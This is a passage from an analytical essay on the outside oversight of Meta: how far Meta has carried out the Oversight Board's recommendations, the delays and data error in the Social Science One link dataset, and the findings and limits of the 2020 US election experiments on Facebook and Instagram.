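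| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

Only 60 recommendations, or 19%, were both complete and verified. Including the partly completed ones brings the total to 107, or 34%. The headline figure covers the first four rows, but those rows add up to 77%, and the annual report doesn't explain the small difference.

The 19% probably understates how much Meta changed. Meta sometimes changes its confidential instructions to moderators, and the Board can't count those changes as verified if Meta publishes nothing about them. The two verified categories also grew by 32 in a year. The 47 recommendations in the fourth row are harder to credit to the Board. If Meta was already doing what the Board asked, the Board changed nothing, and outsiders can't check whether it was.

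The Board rates how Meta responds to the Board's recommendations, and a high rating makes both look good. Even so, the Board rates Meta's responses more strictly than Meta does.

### How Meta completes a recommendation

In Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a public list of its responses, "complete" means that the company has done what its own reply promised. This can be much less than the Board asked for. The Board now ends most recommendations with a test for deciding whether Meta has carried them out, which makes the gap easy to see. In the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta marked all of these as complete:

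| What the Board asked for | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| Notify Instagram users when Meta puts a warning screen over their post | Described its general approach to warning screens online, and conceded that it doesn't explicitly notify users |
| Show that most former users of CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, got access to its replacement within three weeks | Opened a new application portal, and declined to share a list of the former users |
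| Publish research on whether penalties deter accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation | Pointed to changes in its policies and to Community Notes |
| Add "murzyn", a Polish word for a Black person, to its list of Polish slurs | Classed it as a "proxy term", so a post breaks the rules only if it attacks people with the word |

Some of Meta's answers are defensible. It cited its privacy principles for withholding the CrowdTangle list, and it may be right about how Poles use the word. But anyone who saw only the label "complete" would think Meta had done what the Board asked.

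Meta completed two other recommendations largely by pointing to reports that it publishes under the EU's Digital Services Act. After the Trump case, the Board had asked for the number of accounts, pages and profiles that Facebook restricts, broken down by region and country. The reports now give such figures for EU member states. They also cover governments' requests to remove posts, for which Meta publishes a separate report on Turkey. The EU reports contain nothing equivalent for users in India or Brazil, and the law probably did more than the Board to get the European figures published.

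Sometimes "complete" does describe a real reform. Since the case of the Colombian police cartoon, Meta has built a system that detects when an image in its bank of forbidden images suddenly matches a large number of posts. The system then stops removing copies while staff check the image, and stops permanently if they don't finish in time. A slow review now leaves posts up instead of letting removals continue. Meta gave the Board the details confidentially, so outsiders can't tell how many posts the system has saved from removal.

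### Telling users which rule they broke

Users whose posts Facebook removed often didn't know which rule they were accused of breaking, so they partly had to guess what to argue in an appeal. The Board lists six cases and an advisory opinion in which it raised the problem, starting with its first decisions in January 2021. Meta has named the specific rule since 2024, about three years after the Board first asked.

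Meta (2026) also wrote in its human rights report for 2025 that the rate at which it notified users about eligible removals rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram between early 2024 and early 2025. It did not give the starting rates, so the figures don't show how many users still aren't notified.

The Board had complained since 2021 that governments could get posts removed in secret, and it now says Meta notifies all users whose posts it removes at a government's request. Meta's notification rate has reached almost 100%, but that figure covers only posts restricted for breaking local law. It excludes posts that police report for breaking Facebook's or Instagram's own rules, as London's police did with a drill music video.

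A notice can also name the wrong rule. The Board asked Meta to build a way to correct such mistakes, and Meta at first agreed to do part of this. It later dropped the plan, saying that the mistakes were infrequent and that it had "broader company priorities", but it gave no figure for how often they occurred.

This reform helped a very large number of people, and it probably came sooner because the Board kept pressing for it. It didn't require Meta to change any decision about what people may post.

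### The inquiry into Palestinian content

In September 2021, the Board recommended an outside inquiry into whether Facebook's moderation of posts about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was biased. Meta commissioned Business for Social Responsibility, an advisory organization, to examine moderation during the fighting of May 2021. It found that Facebook's moderation appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression. Much of the bias came from poor guidance to moderators and a shortage of staff with the right language skills, which also left some antisemitic posts up.

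In 2022 Meta said it would hire more moderators who could read the relevant dialects, and that it had introduced software to detect rule-breaking posts in Hebrew. This is one of the Board's best results. The inquiry embarrassed Meta and identified causes it could fix, on a subject where almost any change would anger somebody.

Nobody has published a second measurement, though. The inquiry had also recommended that Meta track how common attacks on particular groups are, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts. The Board repeated this advice in 2024, and Meta replied that November that it was assessing whether this was feasible. Its public list still showed that answer in June 2026, although Meta doesn't always keep the list up to date. Without such tracking, it is very hard to say whether the extra moderators and software made Facebook any fairer.

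### Are users better off?

Douek objected that the Board tracks whether Meta makes changes but not whether they improve people's experience or protect their rights. The Board has since obtained better data. But Meta's *Tracking impact* explains that the company measures effects mainly with its own internal data, while the Board checks selected changes with research tools Meta provides.

The clearest benefit so far comes from a change to penalties. Since early 2025, a user who breaks one of the less serious rules for the first time can complete a short educational exercise instead of receiving a strike. In its first advisory opinion, the Board had urged Meta to find alternatives to strikes. Over three months, nearly 3 million people started the exercise and more than 80% finished it, so well over 2 million avoided a strike. These figures don't show whether those users went on to break fewer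 rules. Meta was also loosening enforcement generally in those months, so it may have had its own reasons for the change.

Other figures show only that people used a feature. Meta began labeling AI-made images and videos after the Board recommended it in a case about an altered video of President Biden. Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labeled posts and clicked the labels on 6 million of them, less than 2%. Some people presumably became more skeptical after reading a label without clicking on it, but these figures don't measure how many.

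The Board tried to measure one effect itself, after Meta relaxed its treatment of the word "shaheed". Its data team found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word was 19.5% higher from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. An increase would be expected if Meta had stopped deleting such posts. But the study had no comparison group, and Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in September 2024 and Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, in October. Many people called both men martyrs, and the news alone could have produced an increase of that size.

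Academics independent of both Meta and the Board don't appear to have measured the effect of any of these reforms. Meta could make such measurement much easier by introducing a change to a random group of users first and letting outsiders compare them with everyone else. For now, Douek's objection mostly stands. The Board can show that Meta has made various changes and that millions of people have encountered them, but it can show little else about most of the changes.

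### The rewrite of January 2025

None of these reforms removed anything Meta's leaders badly wanted to keep. The changes of 7 January 2025 were different because Zuckerberg announced them himself and Meta hadn't consulted the Board. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) describes Meta lifting its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on referring to women as "household objects or property". Meta also focused its software on subjects such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and stopped scanning for less severe violations, generally waiting for users to report them instead.

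Meta also ended its fact-checking program in the United States, though it kept using outside fact-checkers elsewhere. American users could instead write Community Notes, which appear under a post only if enough contributors who have usually disagreed in the past find them helpful. Zuckerberg said the old system had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company offered no examples or error rates to support this. The Board had asked more than once for data on Meta's mistakes and hadn't received it.

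The Board's first statement, which welcomed the plan to revise fact-checking, looks weak in hindsight. Some of it had an honest basis, since the Board had spent four years telling Meta that it removed too many legitimate posts. In its human rights report, Meta says it moved to "more reactive enforcement" following the Board's advice in a case about an Iranian woman confronted in the street. The Board wanted Meta to stop mistaking figures of speech for threats, but Meta uses the advice to help justify what seems to be part of a much wider retreat from automatic enforcement.

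### Seventeen recommendations and Meta's reply

The Board was much more critical in April 2025, when it issued its first rulings on posts affected by the new rules. It said that Meta had replaced fact-checking "hastily", as Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* (2025) recalls. It also made 17 recommendations, which Meta answered on 20 June:

- It accepted three in full and one in part.
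- It refused one.
- It said it was assessing the feasibility of the other 12.

Meta accepted three of the recommendations in full. They were to explain its rules on hateful ideologies more clearly, give moderators more examples of such ideologies, and consult affected groups when revising its lists of slurs. All three are sensible, but none would undo anything Meta did in January.

The recommendation Meta refused concerned sweeping attacks on groups, including immigrants. Meta bans its worst category of attack unless the attack targets less than half of a group. When a post doesn't specify, moderators presume it means less than half, which favors leaving the post up. The Board wanted them to presume the opposite unless the post clearly meant less than half. This would have led Meta to remove more posts about immigration, when it had just decided to allow more.

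The Board also made much the same request in three cases. It asked Meta to work out how the new rules might harm LGBTQ people, immigrants and people in the global South, reduce those harms, and report its progress every six months. Meta replied that it had assessed the risks before January and had considered other safeguards, such as users' ability to report posts. By the end of 2025, Meta had "begun considering options" for addressing parts of the request.

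Meta was also still assessing whether it could remove the word "transgenderism" from its hate speech policy. Deleting a word from a web page is technically easy, so "assessing feasibility" was probably a polite way to avoid refusing.

The Board asked Meta to publish a comparison of Community Notes with its old fact-checking program, covering speed, accuracy and volume. Meta said that contributors had become much quicker at reaching agreement and that it was working out how best to share information, but it didn't include any figures.

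Nothing in Meta's published responses up to June 2026 reversed any of the main changes of January 2025. This was the best test of whether the Board could make Meta give up something its leaders wanted, and the Board failed. The Board could still enforce limits on individual posts, but Meta can obey such rulings and keep the policy. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), for example, the Board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a local British politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees.

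### Community Notes outside the United States

Before expanding Community Notes to other countries, Meta asked the Board only what should lead it to leave a country out, such as weak protection for free expression, the absence of a free press or low digital literacy. Meta had already decided that Notes would replace fact-checkers in the United States, and it didn't ask the Board to review that decision.

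The Board answered in March 2026 that, until Meta could demonstrate that it had dealt with the problem, it should not introduce Community Notes in countries where they could put people at risk or make an existing risk worse. Where Notes might only fail to correct deceptive posts, the Board advised Meta to delay or stagger the launch until tests showed that its safeguards worked. It added that several moderate problems could together be reason enough to leave a country out.

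The Board advised Meta on when to hold back, which is more definite than Douek's account of the Board suggests it would be. In June 2026 Meta agreed to follow the advice "in part". The Board therefore had some influence over how Meta expands the program, though it had none over the decision to create it.

### "No Kings" and Brazil's election

The co-chairs' October 2026 statement concerned posts and accounts that Meta had wrongly restricted. "No Kings" is an American protest movement against Donald Trump, and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was running for re-election as Brazil's president. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals, while critics suspected suppression.

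The co-chairs didn't accuse Meta of political bias. The Oversight Board said that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the "No Kings" error, and that the restrictions on Lula's ad accounts, which Meta had imposed under its fraud rules, should have gone to a team of expert reviewers. The co-chairs also reminded Meta that in 2025 it had promised more speech and fewer mistakes. This was a shrewd criticism because it held Meta to its own standard. It also asked less of Meta than the April 2025 recommendations had, since the company already agreed that it should make fewer mistakes.

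Their complaint about missing election data shows how little "implemented" can mean:

1. In 2023, after Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to develop a framework for judging its election work and to report publicly on the results.
2. In June 2025, Meta confirmed that it had implemented the recommendation, with a framework of eight "pillars".
3. In December 2025, the Board called the framework a positive step but said it hadn't yet seen it in use.
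4. In October 2026, with another Brazilian election under way, the co-chairs said Meta still had no public measures of how well its election work performed.

Meta publishes counts of the ads it stores and the accounts it removes. These counts measure how much work its staff and software do, but the removal count would also be high if Meta wrongly removed thousands of campaign accounts.

The co-chairs made no formal recommendation, so Meta had no duty to answer them.

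### Region, political cost and neglect

The Board has had most success with individual posts and with the way Meta treats the people it penalizes. Meta now gives users better notices, more room to explain themselves in an appeal and a chance to avoid a first strike. The Board has also persuaded Meta to relax some rules that led it to remove too much content, such as the one on "shaheed". The Board has had much less success in getting Meta to publish data that would reveal its mistakes, and so far it has not persuaded Meta to reverse a policy that the company's leaders had just adopted.

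Platformer has suggested that the Board does best on issues Meta's leaders care least about. Two commitments that were unlikely to cause Meta trouble in Washington give this some support. In January 2026, Meta agreed to carry out part of a plan to protect journalists' pages in countries that repress the media. In April, it agreed in full to watch for racist uses of emojis around major sporting events such as the World Cup.

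Whether a recommendation conflicts with something Meta's leaders want at the time is a better predictor of Meta's response than region alone. The AI labels came out of a case about an American president, and the alternative to strikes helps Americans as much as anyone. Meta also changed its instructions to moderators to allow more posts that call members of banned groups martyrs, though this carried political risk in the United States. By 2025 Meta's leaders wanted to remove less, so they welcomed advice to punish fewer users but not advice to remove more attacks on immigrants.

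Political risk can't explain all the delays, either. In June 2024 Meta agreed to add links to two US government lists of terrorists to its published rules, but at the end of 2025 it was still only planning to. It's hard to imagine anyone at Meta opposing this, so probably nobody with enough authority cared about adding the links. Much of the Board's advice consists of small clarifications like this one, and in the second half of 2025 Meta listed 34 policy recommendations as still in progress. The policy staff who would normally finish such work had also lost influence that year.

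## Social Science One: foundation money and company data

The Oversight Board repeatedly asked Meta for data that would reveal its mistakes, and often didn't get it. Facebook promised data from the start to the academics who joined Social Science One. Charitable foundations paid for all the research, "thereby removing financial influence from Facebook", according to Social Science One's *Funders*. If overseers are cautious because the company pays them, these academics should have been much freer than the Board.

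### How King and Persily divided the work

Gary King and Nathaniel Persily persuaded eight foundations with differing politics, among them the Charles Koch Foundation and the Democracy Fund, to pool their money so that no study depended on a single donor. The Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit that supports academic research, organized peer review and paid the grants. Facebook agreed to a general topic, elections and democracy. Under King and Persily's two-group model, a commission with inside access then chose the projects, and other academics carried them out. The commission's core members agreed not to publish anything based on the confidential material they saw unless Facebook approved it.

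King and Persily wrote that the commission would also either certify to other scholars that the data were legitimate or announce publicly that Facebook had broken the agreement. The researchers would never see the company's internal records, so they depended on the commission to vouch for the data.

Facebook kept some control. It chose the co-chairs together with the foundations and could stop a project that threatened privacy, trade secrets or its position in a lawsuit. It also described the research as "entirely prospective", meaning it would concern upcoming elections. The data would begin in January 2017, two months after the presidential election that had caused much of the outcry.

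King and Persily defended these limits by pointing out that no company would share data without them, and that foundations and governments also choose which topics they fund. But a foundation that limits topics isn't usually the subject of the research it funds.

### How two months became twenty

The first dataset was to cover web links that people had shared on Facebook, with counts of who had seen and clicked on them. The co-chairs expected it to take about two months. Roughly six months after the July 2018 launch, King and Persily announced in *Update from Gary King and Nate Persily* that Facebook could not yet deliver it. They acknowledged their duty to tell the public if Facebook reneged, for example by withholding embarrassing data, but did not think it had. They said experts had found better ways to protect privacy, and Facebook needed time to build them.

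The delay mattered because the research concerned upcoming elections. When the council named the first grantees in spring 2019, King and Persily stressed that voting in India had already begun and that the European Parliament elections would soon follow (Social Science Space, *SSRC, Social Science One Name Social Media Research Grantees*, 2019). In June, Facebook trained more than 50 researchers to use a secure tool it had built for the project (DeGregorio, Hillenbrand and colleagues, *Preserving privacy while fostering meaningful research on elections and democracy*, 2019), but the full dataset was still not available.

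In August 2019 the foundations gave Facebook until 30 September to provide the full data. They wrote that 83 scholars had received only part of what they had been told to expect, which made some of the approved research impossible. The foundations recommended closing the project if the rest didn't arrive. Nelson (2019), in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, promised that current researchers would keep their full grants whatever happened.

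Separate funding helped because the scholars kept their grants when Facebook failed to deliver, and the funders could complain in public. But the foundations could withdraw only their money for academics, which Facebook could manage without. In a joint statement with Facebook, Social Science One thanked the funders for their "initial support" and said that the work would continue and that more than 60 researchers already had some data.

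Facebook then released a limited dataset of about 32 million links. According to Social Science One, the dataset counted only how often people had shared each link publicly, so it couldn't show how many people had seen a false story. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says* quotes one funder, Arnold, calling the data "not adequate to answer most questions researchers had proposed". The foundations ended their support, and the Hewlett Foundation said the original project would wind down by the end of 2019.

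### Facebook's privacy reasons

Facebook blamed privacy law, in particular the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a consent decree (a binding settlement) with the US Federal Trade Commission. It sometimes argued that these rules barred researchers from analyzing data about individuals even after Facebook had removed identities from the data.

King and Persily disagreed in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*. They thought it was enough to group the data by link, vet the researchers and audit every analysis, and they cited European guidance that seemed to support them. They also conceded that they would not be the ones paying if a court ruled otherwise, and Facebook had just been fined $5 billion after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

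After more than a year of discussion, Facebook accepted a technical solution called differential privacy and released the full dataset in February 2020. It covered 38 million links that people had shared publicly more than about 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. For each link, researchers could see whether fact-checkers had examined it and how many people had viewed, clicked on, shared or reacted to it. Facebook (2020) broke these counts down by age, gender, country and month, and also by political leaning for Americans. King and Persily said no internet company had previously given academics data on who saw what.

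### What the noise does to rare links

Differential privacy adds random noise to data so that nobody can tell from the published figures what any one person did. More exactly, any figure Facebook publishes must be almost equally likely whether or not a particular action, such as one person's click, is in the data. Facebook drew the noise from a bell curve centered on zero, with a different spread for each type of interaction.

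Suppose, for illustration, that the noise added to clicks has a standard deviation of 40. Ten people in some group clicked on a link, and Facebook publishes the number 50. If an eleventh person had clicked, 50 would have been only about 2.5% more likely, so the figure reveals almost nothing about whether that person did. The same noise has very different effects on popular and rare links:

| True number of clicks | Published number, 19 times out of 20 | Possible error |
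|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 19,920 to 20,080 | 0.4% |
| 400 | 320 to 480 | 20% |
| 10 | −70 to 90 | 800% |

For the link with ten clicks, the published number would be negative about 40% of the time. Such small counts are common because even a fairly popular link may get very few clicks in a single month from, say, Danish women over 65.

Adding up clicks across many links helps because the errors partly cancel out. If 10,000 links have ten clicks each, the true total is 100,000, and the noise will usually shift it by less than 8,000. But a disinformation campaign might use only 20 such links. Their true total would be 200 clicks, with a typical error of about 180, so a researcher could hardly tell whether anyone had clicked on them.

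Noise can also distort the relationship between two things. Imagine that a researcher uses clicks on rare links to predict something else, and that the true counts have a standard deviation of 20. An ordinary regression with one predictor would then find only this fraction of the real effect:

20² / (20² + 40²) = 400 / 2,000 = one-fifth

Social Science One warned that in more complicated analyses, noise can exaggerate an effect or even reverse its sign. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022) offered a method that corrects these biases, and Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* recommends it. The correction works because researchers know how much noise Facebook added. It can't recover the detail about rare links or fix a mistake that nobody knows about.

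Facebook added noise to the 100-share cutoff too. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), a link qualified if its public shares plus a small random number exceeded 100, so a link with 97 shares might be included and one with 103 left out.

### The missing half of American users

In August 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, compared the link data with a report Facebook had just published on its most popular posts (Smith 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). The two didn't match, and he told Facebook.

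The American data left out about half of Facebook's US users. Alba (2021), in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, explains that Facebook had included only people who engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear, though it had told the researchers that the data covered everyone. The error went unnoticed for about 18 months after the February 2020 release.

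The Washington Post's *Facebook admits it bungled data it shared with social scientists* (2021) reports that at least 110 researchers had received the flawed data and that dozens of papers relied on it. King said some of the papers might have few or no problems and others might have serious ones. A comparison of liberal and conservative users was presumably less affected than an estimate for all Americans, because the users missing from the data belonged to neither group. Some researchers said they had lost months of work and that doctoral degrees were at risk.

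Facebook apologized on a call with researchers on 10 September. It blamed a "technical error" and promised corrected data, which would take weeks to process. A spokesperson said the company had "proactively told impacted partners", although Giglietto had told Facebook about the error first. The company also said that the data on other countries were sound, another claim the researchers had to take on trust.

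One team later measured the damage to its own work. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note*, had estimated what share of clicks on Facebook went to fake news in December 2018. They compared the link data with browsing records from Nielsen, a market research company:

| Data | Share of clicks going to fake news |
|---|---|
| Nielsen, all links clicked on Facebook | 2.5% |
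| Nielsen, only links that were also in Facebook's dataset | 7% |
| Facebook's dataset, before the correction | 10% |
| Facebook's dataset, after the correction | 7% |

The 100-share cutoff accounts for most of the difference between 2.5% and 7%, because people are more likely to share a fake story publicly than an ordinary link. Researchers knew about the cutoff and could allow for it. The error explains the difference between 7% and 10%. Allen and colleagues had published that difference in July 2021, weeks before Facebook admitted the mistake, but they had no way to tell that an error caused it, because it could also have come from something harmless, such as a different mix of phone and desktop users.

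### Bad faith, or caution and a mistake

BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Said It Would Give Detailed Data To Academics. They're Still Waiting* quotes an unnamed source who said Facebook was holding back because it feared "opening a Pandora's box". Facebook had a motive to delay, since some of the findings were bound to embarrass it. Its privacy argument also looked selective. In December 2019, Social Science One's European advisers and both co-chairs called the situation "untenable" and pointed out that Facebook reviewed and approved businesses for access to its data feeds, and could do the same for scientists. When the error came to light in 2021, Facebook had recently banned the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying misinformation on its platforms, and at least one academic suspected that the error was sabotage.

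The evidence for an honest mistake is much stronger. The error made Facebook look worse, because the missing users clicked on fake news less than the others. A company that wanted to deceive researchers would be unlikely to inflate its own fake news figures, or to publish a report that let Giglietto find the error. Facebook also invited Allen and colleagues to review their work with the corrected data.

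Legal caution probably explains most of Facebook's delay in releasing the data. The company had close to 20 employees on the project, and its lawyers had good reason to be nervous after a $5 billion fine. Joshua Tucker, a New York University political scientist who was waiting for the data, told BuzzFeed News that he did not think Facebook was "stalling for the sake of stalling". But withholding the data reduced both Facebook's legal risk and its risk of embarrassment, so outsiders couldn't easily tell which it cared about more.

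King and Persily had foreseen this problem, so they gave the commission confidential access and a duty to speak up. This worked reasonably well for the delay, which the co-chairs reported repeatedly and, by the end of 2019, quite angrily. It didn't work for the error, because the commission didn't notice it. Persily called the error "a fundamental breach of promises" in 2021, but by then he had left Social Science One.

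### Data that nobody outside could check

The researchers could not check the data against the originals, regardless of the company's motives or who funded their work. The noise hid individual actions, the counts were already grouped by link, and King and Persily had told applicants that "the original data is not on offer". Cody Buntain, a researcher in the group, told The Washington Post that richer data would have let them find the problem sooner through routine checks, and he called it "totally foreseeable".

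The European advisers had warned in December 2019 that all findings depended on trusting the platforms to supply complete and accurate data, and they asked for independent auditors to verify it. When Giglietto, one of the signatories, found the error 20 months later, he had to compare two sets of figures that both came from Facebook. If the company had left the same people out of both, he would not have found the error by comparing them.

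Persily resigned shortly before the 2020 US election to work on keeping it safe and fair, and said he would keep promoting regulation to give academics access to company data. King stayed on with a small endowment and more specific agreements with Facebook, but cautioned in Social Science One's announcement that "we have to see what happens in practice". The partnership continued after the foundations left, and Social Science One's *Request for Proposals* (2021) invited applications for the link data until April 2023.

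Researchers kept using the data after that. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) describes the error as "reportedly retroactively corrected". The match with Nielsen's figures is decent evidence that Facebook corrected at least the data on Americans' clicks on fake news. For the rest of the data, "reportedly" was still accurate.

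## The 2020 US election studies run with Meta

Social Science One gave academics data about what had already happened on Facebook. In 2020 the company also let outside academics help it run experiments on its users during the presidential election. Together they changed what thousands of consenting people saw on Facebook and Instagram, then surveyed them to find out whether their political views had shifted.

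Meta paid for this project, whereas foundations had paid for Social Science One's research. Meta put in $20 million, according to CJR's *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing* (2023). NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, coordinated the project. Because Meta was funding research on itself, the academics relied on rules to keep the company from influencing the results.

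### What the academics secured and what Meta kept

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin led the academic side with Joshua Tucker of New York University, who had earlier waited for Social Science One's data. They chose 15 colleagues to join them. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, set out the main safeguards, and the project's observer described others to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*:

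- None of the academics took money from Meta.
- The team registered its analysis plans before it had the data, so nobody could bury an awkward result by switching to a different analysis.
- An academic led every paper and had the final say over the analysis and the wording. Meta could not block a paper because of what it found.
- Meta's executives were not supposed to see results until a few weeks before publication.
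- Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for three years. He sat in on 350 online meetings, read drafts and emails, and carried out 41 interviews.

Meta kept the raw data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to data on individual users but puts them on the company's payroll. Stroud and Tucker's team refused to become employees. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but they never had the data on their own computers.

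The team also depended on Meta's software to estimate which users were conservative and which posts were political. The company could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Some of the academics wanted to design and test features that might reduce polarization, but Meta allowed experiments only with the platform more or less as it was.

### The four papers of July 2023

On 27 July 2023, Science published three papers from the project and Nature published one. Three of these papers reported experiments that recruited people through invitations at the top of their feeds. About 14.6 million Facebook users saw an invitation and 193,880 of them, or 1.3%, agreed to take part, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Each experiment changed some participants' feeds for about three months, starting in late September 2020, and left a control group's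 feeds unchanged. One of the main outcomes the academics measured was affective polarization, dislike of the other party that goes beyond disagreement on issues.

Andrew Guess and colleagues tested a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Frances Haugen had recommended this reform, and some members of Congress favored it. The experiment had about 23,000 participants on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. Participants given the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil posts fell by almost half. Participants' polarization, knowledge of the election and likelihood of voting did not change significantly.

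Another experiment removed reshares, posts that people pass on from others. Reshares help posts go viral, so critics had long blamed them for spreading inflammatory material. Without them, participants saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about recent events, although *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) cautions that this may not hold for all users. Participants' political attitudes did not detectably change.

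Nyhan and colleagues looked at echo chambers. For the median American user, 50.4% of what Facebook showed came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, and 14.7% came from the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, and news and explicit politics each made up about 7% of what the median user saw. For 23,377 participants, the team then compared an ordinary feed with one that pushed all like-minded sources down:

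| | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Posts from the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Posts from sources in between | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

People with the changed feed were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, and Nyhan and colleagues found no subgroup in which it did.

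The fourth paper, by Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues, was an observational study of 208 million American users and about 640,000 links to political news. It compared the stories people could have seen, those Facebook showed them and those they reacted to. Liberals and conservatives mostly saw different news. The news websites that conservatives saw on Facebook had audiences that were, on average, about 35 percentage points more conservative than the audiences of those that liberals saw. Most sources that spread misinformation had mainly conservative audiences.

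The paper concluded that Facebook's ranking added to this separation. In *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, Messing (2023) disputed this. A site like YouTube carries videos from both sides, so it looks politically mixed if researchers count by website. When they count individual links, the separation is greater even before ranking, and ranking makes no meaningful difference to it overall. González-Bailón and her coauthor David Lazer replied that ranking increased the separation for posts by users and pages but greatly reduced it for posts in groups. Ranking therefore did shape what people saw, but the evidence doesn't support the simple claim that Facebook's algorithm drives Americans apart.

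### Leaving Facebook, removing ads and removing falsehoods

In May 2024, the project published a paper on what happened when people stopped using Facebook or Instagram. The team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. It paid about a quarter of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to stay away for one week. People who left Facebook knew less about recent news. They also seemed slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, but this was not statistically significant once the team allowed for the number of outcomes it tested. Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on each platform, which was not significant either. In a follow-up, the same people reported feeling slightly better after leaving Facebook.

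Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues found no detectable effect of political advertising in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. They removed political ads from the feeds of some of their 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram for the six weeks before the election. The campaigns had shown most presidential ads to their own supporters, and nearly half of the ads asked for donations, so the ads had few chances to change anyone's mind.

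The most recent study, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026), examined sources that repeatedly publish misinformation. Removing their posts from people's feeds cut exposure by about 70% but had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had seen the most of these posts.

*Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, reports that untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of the material. Because most people saw so little of it, cutting it by 70% removed only about three of the 250 posts a participant saw each day. A source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it at least twice, so the figures leave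 out misleading posts that nobody checked. One estimate for COVID vaccines put the total impact of such unflagged posts at 46 times that of everything the fact-checkers flagged.

Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States in 2025, so it can no longer apply this remedy there. The project published its evidence on how the remedy worked more than a year later.

### What three months in one election can show

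Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of their eight main measures. A standard deviation reflects how much people ordinarily differ from one another, and 0.12 is a small fraction of that. However, Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, which makes 0.12 equal to nearly six years of growth.

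Most of Nyhan and colleagues' actual estimates were 0.03 or less, and 0.03 is still about a year and a half's growth. The drop among people who left the platforms was about the same size. A change that large within a few weeks would matter a great deal if it were real and kept building up, but these experiments could not show whether it was real.

The participants had also used Facebook before the experiments began, many of them for years. If its ranking had already shaped their opinions, three months of a different feed might not undo that. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the results depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, which counts somewhat against this explanation. For ethical reasons, they reduced the number of like-minded posts people saw rather than increasing it, and they warned that the harm from an increase might be larger than the benefit from a reduction.

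Later research on X, formerly Twitter, gives this warning some support. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched the ranking algorithm on for people who had been using a chronological feed, and off for people who had been using the algorithm. They suspected that Meta's experiment had found no effect because a person's first exposure to an algorithm has lasting effects. They did find an effect on opinions, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). The finding on X doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had the same effect.

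David Garcia, a professor at the University of Konstanz, raised a different problem in comments that CJR reported. The experiments changed individuals' feeds, but polarization is "a collective phenomenon". A participant with a chronological feed still had friends whose posts reflected what Facebook's algorithm had shown them, and politicians and news outlets kept writing for that algorithm. Changing individual feeds therefore couldn't show how much the algorithm adds to polarization across society.

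Wagner thought the timing also made an effect less likely, because an election campaign was probably when researchers were least likely to see polarization fall. He would have preferred to start nearly two years earlier, but Meta only offered the opportunity in spring 2020, and the team had to rush to design the studies.

Even so, the experiments produced useful evidence. They tested three proposed remedies for polarization (a chronological feed, fewer reshares and weaker echo chambers), and none made Americans less polarized within three months. This is awkward for some of Meta's critics, since a law requiring chronological feeds might have shown people more misinformation without making them less hostile to each other.

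### The emergency changes to the feed

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter published in Science in September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues challenged the chronological-feed paper. They pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures around the election to calm its platforms. The control group therefore had Facebook's normal feed for only part of the experiment, and the paper hadn't mentioned this.

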